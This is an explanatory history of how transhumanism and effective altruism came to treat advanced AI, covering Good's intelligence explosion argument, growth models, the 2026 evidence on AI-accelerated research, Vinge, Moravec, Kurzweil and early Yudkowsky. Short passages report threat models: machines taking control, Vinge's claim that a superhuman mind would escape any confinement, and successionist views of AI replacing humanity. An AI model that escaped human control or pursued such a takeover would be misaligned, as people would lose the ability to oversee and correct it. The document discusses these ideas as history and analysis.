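# How transhumanists and effective altruists have treated advanced AI

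## What each movement means by improvement

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits of lifespan, intelligence and wellbeing. Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and then doing it. Each term also refers to the movement around the idea. Transhumanism took shape as a philosophy around 1990, though the biologist Julian Huxley had used the word in 1957. Effective altruism got its name in 2011. The two movements share members and ideas, and many people in both now think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

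Transhumanists came to AI from the question of what a human being could become, and effective altruists from the question of where a pound or an hour of work would help others most. Someone can care a great deal about one question and find the other largely irrelevant.

### Transhumanism: becoming more than human

Julian Huxley wrote in *Transhumanism* (1957; reprinted 2015) that humanity had become "managing director of the biggest business of all", evolution, without being asked whether it wanted the job. He thought that most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual potential, and that the species as a whole could transcend itself if it chose to. The methods he proposed were mostly old: education, more attractive towns, techniques of spiritual experience, and a population policy. He barely mentioned machines. He also expected human nature to remain, with "man remaining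 man, but transcending himself". He described a duty to ourselves, to realise and enjoy our capacities, and a duty to others, including future generations. An effective altruist could accept the duty to others as he stated it.

The essay's call for society to aim at the "quality of people, not mere quantity" has aged badly. Huxley wrote it while US states were still sterilising people by force. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) puts the American total at some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963. Because of that history, advocates of human improvement still have to show how their proposals differ from the old eugenics. Transhumanists usually answer by appealing to individual choice, which recurs throughout the movement's later documents.

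The philosopher Max More developed the first detailed version of transhumanism. According to his *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (2013), the modern movement coined the word independently and learned of Huxley's usage only years later. More's 1990 essay defined transhumanism as a family of life philosophies that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form through science and technology. The first version of the Principles of Extropy appeared the same year. "Extropy" was a metaphor for the extent of a living system's or organisation's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. By 2003 there were seven principles. The most relevant here is self-transformation, which means "affirming continual ethical, intellectual, and physical self-improvement" through learning, critical thinking, personal responsibility and experiment, with help from technology. This process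 has no end point, and More said explicitly that he was not describing a state of perfection.

More dropped Huxley's "man remaining man". He regarded human nature as one point along an evolutionary pathway, to which no one owed loyalty. He hoped that people would become posthuman, free of disease, ageing and inevitable death, with far greater powers of thought and bodies they had chosen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the same view, and his *Transhumanist Values* calls human nature "a work-in-progress, a half-baked beginning". Neither thought a good outcome was certain. More warned that the technologies that could transform people for the better could also do great damage, by accident or by design.

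That warning is prominent in *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), the closest thing the movement has to a creed. It sets out the common ground of an international group that included More and Bostrom, and others have since amended it. In the version that the board of the organisation Humanity+ adopted in 2009, the signatories favour wide personal choice over memory aids, life extension, reproductive technologies and much else. They also want heavy funding for reducing existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. And they advocate the wellbeing of all sentience, including animals and any future artificial intellects.

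### Where treatment stops and enhancement starts

Transhumanists want more than medicine, so they need a way to tell enhancement from treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025) defines an enhancement as a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what restores or sustains health. A surgeon who strengthens a cyclist's injured ankle is treating it, but the same operation on a healthy ankle, done to win races, is an enhancement. Because the distinction depends on use, no technology is an enhancement in itself, and the developers of even very exotic technologies can nearly always point to a medical use.

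The line between treatment and enhancement is clear in principle but hard to draw in practice. If treatment means restoring patients to what is normal for their age and sex, vaccines are a problem, because they can raise resistance to disease above the normal range, yet almost nobody wants to exclude them from medicine. If treatment instead means responding to a diagnosable disease, growth hormone counts as treatment for a patient with a deficiency but not for one with normal levels, which seems right. Ageing is harder to classify. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, notes that biomedical scientists increasingly see it as a disease. If it is one, a drug that stopped ageing would be therapy, yet most people who write about the ethics of enhancement treat a dramatically longer life as a textbook enhancement.

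In the ethics literature, "enhancement" mostly means changes to bodies and brains, which includes a brain implant but not a very good software assistant. Max More used "technology" far more broadly, to include psychological methods and the design of organisations and economies. On his usage, a person who thinks better with a machine's help has already begun the kind of improvement transhumanists seek.

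The dispute over how far enhancement should go is separate from the one over where medicine ends. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose terms Blackford adopts, calls an enhancement moderate if it brings an ability to a level within or close to what is now possible for humans, and radical if it goes far beyond that. He uses Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting, and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997, as markers of what is now possible. A device that let someone run like a cheetah would clearly be radical, but a drug that let them run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds would be arguable.

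Agar welcomes moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which he thinks people would turn down if they understood it. Blackford is more open to radical enhancement but sees a difficulty that ordinary choices do not raise to the same degree. Radically enhanced people would judge the outcome by values that the enhancement had altered, so their being glad afterwards would show very little about whether they had chosen well. He takes this as some reason to go step by step, even for those who favor the end result. That seems right, and the concern applies most strongly to More's version of the project, which sets no stopping point.

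### Effective altruism: doing more with what one has

Peter Singer made the moral argument behind effective altruism in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), before the movement existed. He was writing about nine million refugees from East Bengal, for whom the British government had given less than £15 million while committing more than £275 million to developing Concorde. He argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Anyone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning, for example, should wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. Singer argued that the duty to help is the same when the person in need is far away, or when many other people could help but don't. It follows that buying clothes to look smart is wrong when the money could keep a stranger alive, although most people would consider giving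 the money away generous rather than obligatory.

Much of that essay concerns whether to give and how much. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, shifted the emphasis to how effectively people give. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) recalls that seventeen people chose the name in December 2011, while setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism. He defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. This definition covers making each pound go further but not giving more, so it demands no sacrifice.

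In a 2015 survey, 80% of the leaders he consulted wanted no sacrifice clause. The wider membership's views were closer to Singer's. Of 1,843 people who answered a 2017 survey, 56.5% thought of effective altruism as a duty or obligation and 37.7% as an opportunity, though the sample was self-selected.

MacAskill provisionally takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. More precisely, if two worlds contain the same finite set of people, and the people in one can be paired with the people in the other so that each pair has the same level of wellbeing, then the worlds are equally good. For example, if two people swapped levels of wellbeing, the world would be no better or worse. An effective altruist who accepts this has no special reason, as an effective altruist, to improve their own life before anyone else's.

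Effective altruists emphasize effectiveness because the differences between ways of helping look enormous. *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the movement, recounts a 2013 paper by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord took data on about 100 health interventions in developing countries and compared the years of illness each prevented per dollar. The best was around 50 times better than the median and around 10,000 times better than the worst.

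Two practices follow from this way of thinking. One is the giving pledge that Giving What We Can started in 2009. *The 10% Pledge* commits a person to give at least a tenth of their income, until retirement, to whichever organisations they believe can use it best. Giving What We Can counts 11,153 pledgers in 118 countries, up from the roughly 3,500 that MacAskill reported in 2019. It also offers a pledge, taken by 22 people, to give away everything above a chosen allowance, which is much closer to what Singer's principle requires.

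The other practice is choosing a career by what it does for others. The charity 80,000 Hours is named after the number of hours in a career, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year over 40 years. According to Publishers Weekly's *80,000 Hours*, a review of the charity's 2026 career guide, co-founder Benjamin Todd tells readers to forget following their passion and "get good at something that helps others". To choose which problem to work on, effective altruists compare problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability.

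Getting good at something is self-improvement, and effective altruists do plenty of it. 80,000 Hours' *All the evidence-based advice we've found on how to be more successful* covers sleep, exercise, back pain, therapy, habits, learning and the use of the latest AI tools. But the reasons it gives are mostly about helping others. Even people who want only to help others should look after themselves, it argues, because those who neglect themselves burn out and help less. Singer had made the same concession about overwork in 1972. Near the end, the guide states, "Nothing listed here is worth much unless you use it for good ends." Its advice is not purely instrumental, since it also recommends mental health treatment for the reader's own sake. Still, a transhumanist of More's sort would think it had its priorities in the wrong order.

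Both groups prize clear thinking as a form of self-improvement. People who say they are 80% sure that an answer falls within some range are right only half to two-thirds of the time, and 80,000 Hours reports that an hour of training significantly reduces this error. In 2013, More noted that many transhumanists were preoccupied with cognitive biases, especially on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. LessWrong is the home of the rationalist community, which formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and overlaps with both movements. Transhumanists may want a clearer mind for its own sake, while effective altruists want one chiefly to make fewer bad grants.

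### An illustrative sum

A simple formula puts the two ideas of improvement side by side:

good done = resources × good per unit of resources

If someone works 2,000 hours a year on a project of median quality, and each hour does one unit of good, then doubling the person's capacities makes each hour do two units. All the numbers here are illustrative, and the 50 is taken from Ord's ratio.

| | Hours' worth of work | Good per hour | Good done |
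|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Capacities doubled | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 |
| Same effort, option 50 times better | 2,000 | 50 | 100,000 |
| Both | 4,000 | 50 | 200,000 |

The effective altruist's case is that changing what a person works on beats doubling their abilities by a factor of 25. But the two effects multiply, so enhancing people is worth more to everyone else when they choose better projects. Doubling a person's abilities is worth 2,000 units if they work on the median project and 100,000 if they have already switched.

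There is some reason to doubt the factor of 50. An intervention can rank first partly because errors in the estimates favoured it. Comparing the best option with the median also gives a larger factor than comparing it with the average. Ord's figures were roughly lognormal, with a long tail of very good options, so the average was about three to five times the median. Someone who now picks at random would therefore gain a factor of perhaps 10 to 15 by switching to the best. Estimates of what health programmes achieve per dollar also may not apply to hours spent on a career. But switching would still beat doubling at a much smaller factor, because the new option only has to be more than twice as good as the old one, provided the person is equally able to do it.

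The comparison is also unfair to transhumanists because it considers enhancing only one person, whereas Huxley wanted the whole species to improve. If a cheap, safe drug made a million people 1% more capable, each working on a median project, it would add 20 million units a year. Helping to develop it might be one of the best ways for an effective altruist to spend an hour. 80,000 Hours lists better reasoning and cognition as a cause, but its *Improving individual reasoning or cognition* rates it only "sometimes recommended", below the charity's top priorities.

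### What the sum leaves out

A person's capacities are an input in the formula, but many transhumanists value them partly for their own sake. Someone who wants to live for 300 years, or to understand mathematics that no present human brain can hold, needn't think that this will help anybody else. That person's extra wellbeing counts towards the good done, but it is one person's among billions, and paying for it will nearly always do less good than buying bed nets. If a larger mind is worth having apart from any wellbeing it brings, a sum of wellbeing leaves that value out. Freedom is just as hard to fit into the formula. The Declaration's signatories want people to be able to choose their own modifications, even when the money would do more good elsewhere. MacAskill's definition leaves room for this, since it doesn't specify how much of their resources people must put towards doing good.

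The philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh objects to the fixation on self-improvement itself. Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Self-Improvement*, argues that apps, workshops and life hacks have left people restless and anxious, and that AI and big data now also measure and compare them. In a January 2023 interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, he suggested that people "focus less on changing the self and more on changing society". He reasons that the economic and environmental crises that make people miserable are shared problems with social causes, so people can't remove them by working on their own minds or bodies. Meanwhile an industry makes money from their attempts, a system he calls wellness capitalism, and he regards AI coaching and brain chips as its newest products.

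This criticism applies more strongly to More's self-transformation than to Huxley, who also wanted to rebuild the social environment. It applies less clearly to effective altruists. They seldom improve themselves for the sake of it, but the pledge and the career guide are both meant for an individual deciding what to do. However, MacAskill includes think tanks and party politics among the careers members have gone into, and his definition doesn't favour private charity over political change.

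James Hughes, a sociologist who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, gave a transhumanist's response to Coeckelbergh's book in *Self-Absorption in the Digital Era* (Hughes 2023). He praises the book and accepts much of its complaint about narcissism. But he finds it a little reductive to tie so much to self-improvement, because companies selling food and entertainment appeal to people's weaknesses at least as often as to their aspirations. He also finds the practical advice thin. Hughes reads Coeckelbergh as accepting that enhancement technologies are useful and inevitable. Coeckelbergh does deny that drugs, virtual reality or brain-machine interfaces can give what the older and more arduous spiritual disciplines give. The two are still much closer than the book's rhetoric suggests, and neither is asking for a ban.

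### Where AI enters the sum

AI could raise either term of the formula. It adds to resources when software does work that people would otherwise do, or lets one person do the work of several. It raises the good per unit when it finds a cheaper cure, or shows a donor that their money would do more good elsewhere. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, so it could raise both. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Some expect it to follow AGI quickly through an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving the design of AI.

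The good per unit can also fall below zero, and then more resources make things worse. This is why effective altruists are interested in alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Nobody knows beforehand how a powerful system will turn out, so effective altruists usually reason in terms of expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a project has a 90% chance of gaining 1,000 units and a 10% chance of losing 20,000. Its expected value is 900 minus 2,000, or a loss of 1,100, although success is nine times as likely as failure. Much of the later argument over AI is about how large the loss from failure could be, and longtermists, who give the long-run future priority, think it could be very large.

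AI also changes how much career advice is worth. In *I'm publishing a book*, which announces the 2026 guide, Todd says some people have joked that he should rename the guide *8,000 Hours*. He lists a new chapter on which skills will be most valuable as AI advances and another on the most pressing AI risks.

For transhumanists, a thinking machine may be a beneficiary of improvement as well as a tool. The Declaration's clause on artificial intellects includes them among the minds whose wellbeing counts. MacAskill's rule that everyone's wellbeing counts equally would also cover machines if they turned out to have wellbeing.

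## 1957 to 1999: Intelligent machines as the next stage of human improvement

When Julian Huxley proposed in 1957 that the human species transcend itself, he had schools, towns and population policy in mind. Five years later, the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, gave machines the main role. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good 1962), he suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could educate it, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and that science would then advance faster than ever before.

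Good saw breeding better people as a fallback in case machine intelligence had a ceiling. The main hope of explosive progress would then come from "specially bred men and women", he wrote. He thought there was probably no ceiling, but allowed that one might hold until these bred geniuses worked on the problem.

Turing had already predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments). Muehlhauser dates Good's first account of how this might happen to 1959, but the version people still quote is from 1965.

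### Good's argument

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He meant one that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work, which is close to what people now call superintelligence. The argument has four steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
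2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. The better machines would be better designers too, and could design better ones still, until they had left human intelligence far behind.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

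Step 3 follows from the first two by definition, so the argument depends on steps 1 and 4. Good defended step 1 against the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine with human intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He thought they would more likely than not do so within the twentieth century, but they did not. He was more accurate about the method, expecting a very large artificial neural network that could handle ordinary language and learned partly by positive and negative reinforcement. That is a fair description of today's leading systems.

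Step 4 is less certain than Good's "unquestionably" suggests. His definition compares the machine with any one person, and no one person designs a modern computer chip. A machine could be better at chip design than every individual engineer but worse than the whole industry. Good's 1962 essay contains part of an answer, because he expected machines to link up and act as one. Software can also be copied, so a single machine that outperforms any engineer can become a million of them if there are enough computers to run them. The harder problem is that a machine can be better than people at design, but not by enough to keep the process going.

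Good didn't assume that the explosion would benefit humanity. He jokingly valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. According to its abstract, a paper he published in 1970 proposed an association to deal with the dangers (Good 1970).

### How fast an explosion would go

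A simple growth model shows what step 4 requires. Let *I* be the intelligence of the best machine, *t* time, and *c* a positive constant:

dI/dt = c·I^a

The exponent *a* measures how strongly present intelligence speeds up further improvement. Dividing both sides by *I* gives the proportional growth rate, c·I^(a−1), and there are three cases:

- If *a* is below 1, the proportional rate falls as *I* rises. Machines keep improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
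- If *a* equals 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential, like compound interest.
- If *a* is above 1, the rate itself rises, and *I* reaches infinity at a finite date.

The table starts each case at *I* = 1 with *c* = 0.5 per year.

| Years | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4.00 |
| 1.9 | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20.00 |
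| 10 | 12.25 | 148.41 | infinite at 2 years |

After six months the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart, so it would be very hard to predict an explosion from early data.

The last column is also a familiar story about generations of machines. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last and takes half as long to build. The first takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and the total is

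12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 24 months

Infinitely many generations fit into two years. Any constant ratio below 1, not just one half, gives a finite total. If each generation took 90% as long as the last, the total would be 120 months. If each took as long as the last, the total would have no limit, and growth would be ordinary exponential growth.

Nothing real becomes infinite, so some factor the model leaves out must have become dominant by the date when the model predicts infinite growth. The exponent *a* also depends on the unit used to measure machine intelligence, and there is no natural unit. Steady exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one, so the same history can have *a* = 1 or *a* = 0. People who argue about whether progress is "accelerating" sometimes disagree only about which scale to use.

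### What could stop it

Returns may diminish, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose the generations still arrive after 12, 6 and 3 months, and so on, but the first doubles capability, the second adds 50%, the third 25%, and so on. Infinitely many generations would still arrive within 24 months, but none would be five times as capable as the original machine.

Physical bottlenecks are the other possibility. In the halving story, the eleventh generation takes under nine hours and the twentieth takes about a minute, but nobody can build a chip factory, or train and test a large model, in a minute. If every generation must take at least a month, the machine is still over 100,000 times as capable after three years. If the minimum is a year, it is eight times as capable after the same period. So a bottleneck can prevent an explosion in the mathematical sense but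 still allow growth that most people would call an explosion, if the slowest unavoidable step is short enough.

The same problem arises within a single project. If a fifth of the time is spent waiting for experiments that faster thinking can't shorten, even infinitely fast researchers would finish only five times sooner. But better researchers might need fewer experiments, and how much time that could save is one of the main disagreements today.

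Many now debate a narrower version of Good's argument, the software-only singularity. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil describes it as a feedback loop that runs on fixed computing power and a roughly fixed supply of real data. AI systems learn to use those resources far more efficiently for AI research, which produces better AI systems, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. It might produce ten years of progress in six months. This version avoids the chip-factory problem but requires a very long run of software improvements.

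### AI research done by AI, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the sceptics had a good case. Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu expected the transformation in 2045 or later and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025). That July the evaluation group METR published a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

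The evidence from late 2026 is very different. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

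METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But their estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

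Other company figures are consistent with this. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to a September report (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Patel also reports that the top tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. METR's estimate is more informative than these spending figures, which measure effort.

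It is unclear how close this is to Good's step 4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI in a continuing loop, less than a year away. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he grants that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. A very good tool might double the speed of research once without speeding it up further. For an explosion, the gains made at double speed have to produce another increase in speed, and then another. We would expect METR's result early in an explosion, but also if the tool were merely very good.

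Patel argues that the loop will close. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics impressed him. It went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields. Patel replies that AI developers mostly don't need that, because they want whatever makes training work better, and a system can make a lot of progress by persistently trying combinations of known ideas and measuring the results.

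Good may have assumed more than he needed to. A machine that surpassed us only at AI research might start the process, and the other abilities would come later. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits them in ordinary jobs. This doesn't refute the narrower argument, which still depends on AI research leading to the other abilities.

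When Erdil, by then at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026, their views were closer than their reputations suggest. Erdil gave the software-only singularity a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil argued that the present evidence isn't strong enough to justify high confidence in such a long chain of improvements. That seems fair, but a chance of up to 20% within three years is still very high for a sceptic.

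Supporting human enhancement doesn't require believing in an intelligence explosion either. Ramez Naam, whose book *More Than Human* is about biological enhancement, wrote the sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam 2026). In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay later questioned whether the explosion is the right thing to argue about (Smith 2026).

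### Amplify people or build machines

Good left open what people would do once machines had surpassed them. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, took up this question at a NASA symposium in 1993. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), he named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity because he thought our existing models of the world would stop working at that point.

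Vinge thought that making people smarter with machines, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably much easier than pure AI. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so extending one should be easier than working out what a mind is and building another. His proposals were mostly modest, such as better team software, portable network access, and chess tournaments for mixed teams of people and computers. He also discussed direct links to the brain, and thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to choose from menus.

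Vinge had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer, but concluded that he couldn't say so. He wrote that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because people carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, and that a mind built from scratch might be much more benign. This challenges the assumption that keeping humans involved keeps the result humane. The argument isn't decisive, because a mind built from scratch might not care about us at all, and Vinge himself listed human extinction among the possibilities.

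He didn't think anyone could choose to avoid the Singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only let someone else get there first. He also didn't think people could confine a superhuman machine, because a person locked up by jailers who thought a million times more slowly would eventually find a way out. He worried less about a machine's speed than about how much better it might think. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight, and he expected a similar gap between us and the strongest kind of superhuman mind.

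The Extropians were more optimistic. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and in 1992 founded an institute that ran conferences and an email list. According to Bostrom, the Extropians' principles included "dynamic optimism" and "intelligent technology". In the 1990s, those principles listed AI, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and links between brains and computers as tools for self-transformation.

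Their early politics affected how they thought about control. Good had wanted a single machine under the United Nations, to prevent conflict between rival machines. The Extropians at first favoured "spontaneous order", a libertarian principle that More later replaced with "open society", which still called for decentralised power. Decentralisation works well for tools that many people can own and use. It is less reassuring if the first machine to gain a lead can keep it, because then whoever controls that machine, or the machine itself, has the central control that the Extropians opposed.

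Extropians argued among themselves about Vinge's ideas. In September 1998, the programmer Hal Finney asked on the Extropians email list whether posthumans would be understandable. He called it an attractive analogy that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects. If it held, any attempt to predict posthumans would be hopeless, and there would be little basis for optimism or pessimism. Extropians who expected things to go well therefore had to think that people could still understand some of what came next.

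### Descendants or merger

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the prospect of machines succeeding humanity. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that culture had already overtaken genes as the main channel of human inheritance, and that intelligent robots would carry on that inheritance without us. They would work for us for a while and then, like grown children, go their own way as humanity gradually disappeared. People who wanted to join them could have their minds copied into machines. Today's successionists, who think it acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, have taken up much the same idea.

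Moravec estimated how much computing it would take to match a human brain by comparing the retina with computer vision programs. Vinge reports that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 agreed with Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more than people assumed, and that the computers of the day could be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain.

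The argument is weakest where it compares machines to children. Parents are often happy to be outlived by their children because they love them and have passed on some of what they care about. A machine might inherit our science but none of our concern for one another. Moravec's picture is attractive to the extent that someone makes sure machines inherit what is worth passing on, and it isn't clear that competition between companies would ensure this. Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed the same problem in part of their 2026 debate, under the heading "Will superintelligence be like descendants or invaders?"

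In Vinge's best case, humans became "their own successors", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast roughly that. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that by 2099 there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) set the Singularity in 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept the date. He relied less than Good on machines designing machines and more on long-run trends in the price of computing. His curves rise steeply but never reach infinity, so he chose 2045 by judging when total computing power would become overwhelming.

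| Kurzweil's forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 computer does 20 million billion calculations a second, his figure for the brain | about 2020 | Missed |
| AI reaches human level and passes a demanding Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Tiny robots in the brain connect it to computers | 2030s | No working device |
| Machine intelligence created in a year is a billion times all human intelligence in 2005 | 2045 | Open |

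In a Turing test, a judge holds text conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute tests picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor is harder to win because it requires hours of questioning. Kurzweil's date of 2029 seemed far too early to most people in 1999, but it is now later than Kokotajlo expects and only a year before Patel's latest date for superintelligence.

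The forecasts for machines have therefore held up much better than the forecast for brains. This is a particular problem for merger, because Kurzweil expected people to grow along with their machines. If superintelligence arrives years before a good connection to the brain, people will be trying to join minds already far more capable than their own. Those minds might design the connection for us, if their goals were compatible with ours.

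## 2000 to 2010: Transhumanists divide over the danger of superintelligence

The Extropians argued about superintelligent machines throughout the 1990s, often discussing their dangers. On 1 January 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist aged 20, sent their email list a plan for building one. Ten years later he worked at an institute whose stated aim was to prevent such a machine from causing a catastrophe. Some transhumanists made the same shift, while others thought he had convinced himself of an exaggerated danger.

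### Outracing nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set a target date of 2010 for what Vinge had called the Singularity, though he would have preferred 2005. He proposed to reach it with a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and improves itself through the loop Good had described. In 1999 he had started an email list that, according to its announcement, *Singularitarians*, was for people who wanted the Singularity "as fast as possible".

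In 2000, Yudkowsky was already worried about human extinction, but he saw AI as the remedy. He thought that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, and that only a mind much better than ours could reliably prevent this. He was therefore in a hurry to build one. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote.

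Under the plan, supporters were also to oppose any regulation of AI and, if it passed, evade it by moving the project to Australia or even China. In a hostile essay, *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) remarks on how dramatically Yudkowsky has changed his mind since. Yudkowsky now campaigns for governments to ban the research he once wanted to protect from regulation.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It gained charitable status in spring 2001. In the announcement, which appears in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky said its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity".

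### The best use of a charitable dollar

That April, Yudkowsky was arguing with other transhumanists about where money should go. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had suggested that the Extropy Institute give some to the relief charity CARE. He argued that nobody knew how long the Singularity would take or what it would do, and that if it took 30 years, educating the poor in the meantime would do a great deal of good.

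Yudkowsky (2001), in *Maximizing results of efforts*, replied that both relief and the Singularity deserved money, and that the next dollar should go where it would achieve the most. He argued that because the world was spending tens of thousands of times as much on relief as on the Singularity, relief had used up its best opportunities, while the Singularity was at "the Point of Enormous Leverage". Effective altruists would later make the same kind of argument under the name of neglectedness.

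The Institute soon made the same case to the public. In *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced new web pages on 1 October, including one on why small donations matter. Gleiberman (2023) quotes that page at length in *Effective Altruism*, which argues that effective altruism is a vehicle for transhumanism. The Institute asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" It called the Singularity the most effective investment it knew for bringing "the largest possible amount of real good to the greatest number of people". On another page, it described smarter-than-human AI as a direct solution to cancer, AIDS, hunger and poverty.

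This is very close to MacAskill's definition of effective altruism, nine years before the movement had a name. But Toby Ord could rank health programmes because other people had measured their results, whereas the Institute had one untried project and gave donors no comparable measurements. An extra dollar can have a larger effect in a neglected field, but that effect may be bad. If a seed AI could turn out badly, paying for one might do more harm than any other donation ever made.

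### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

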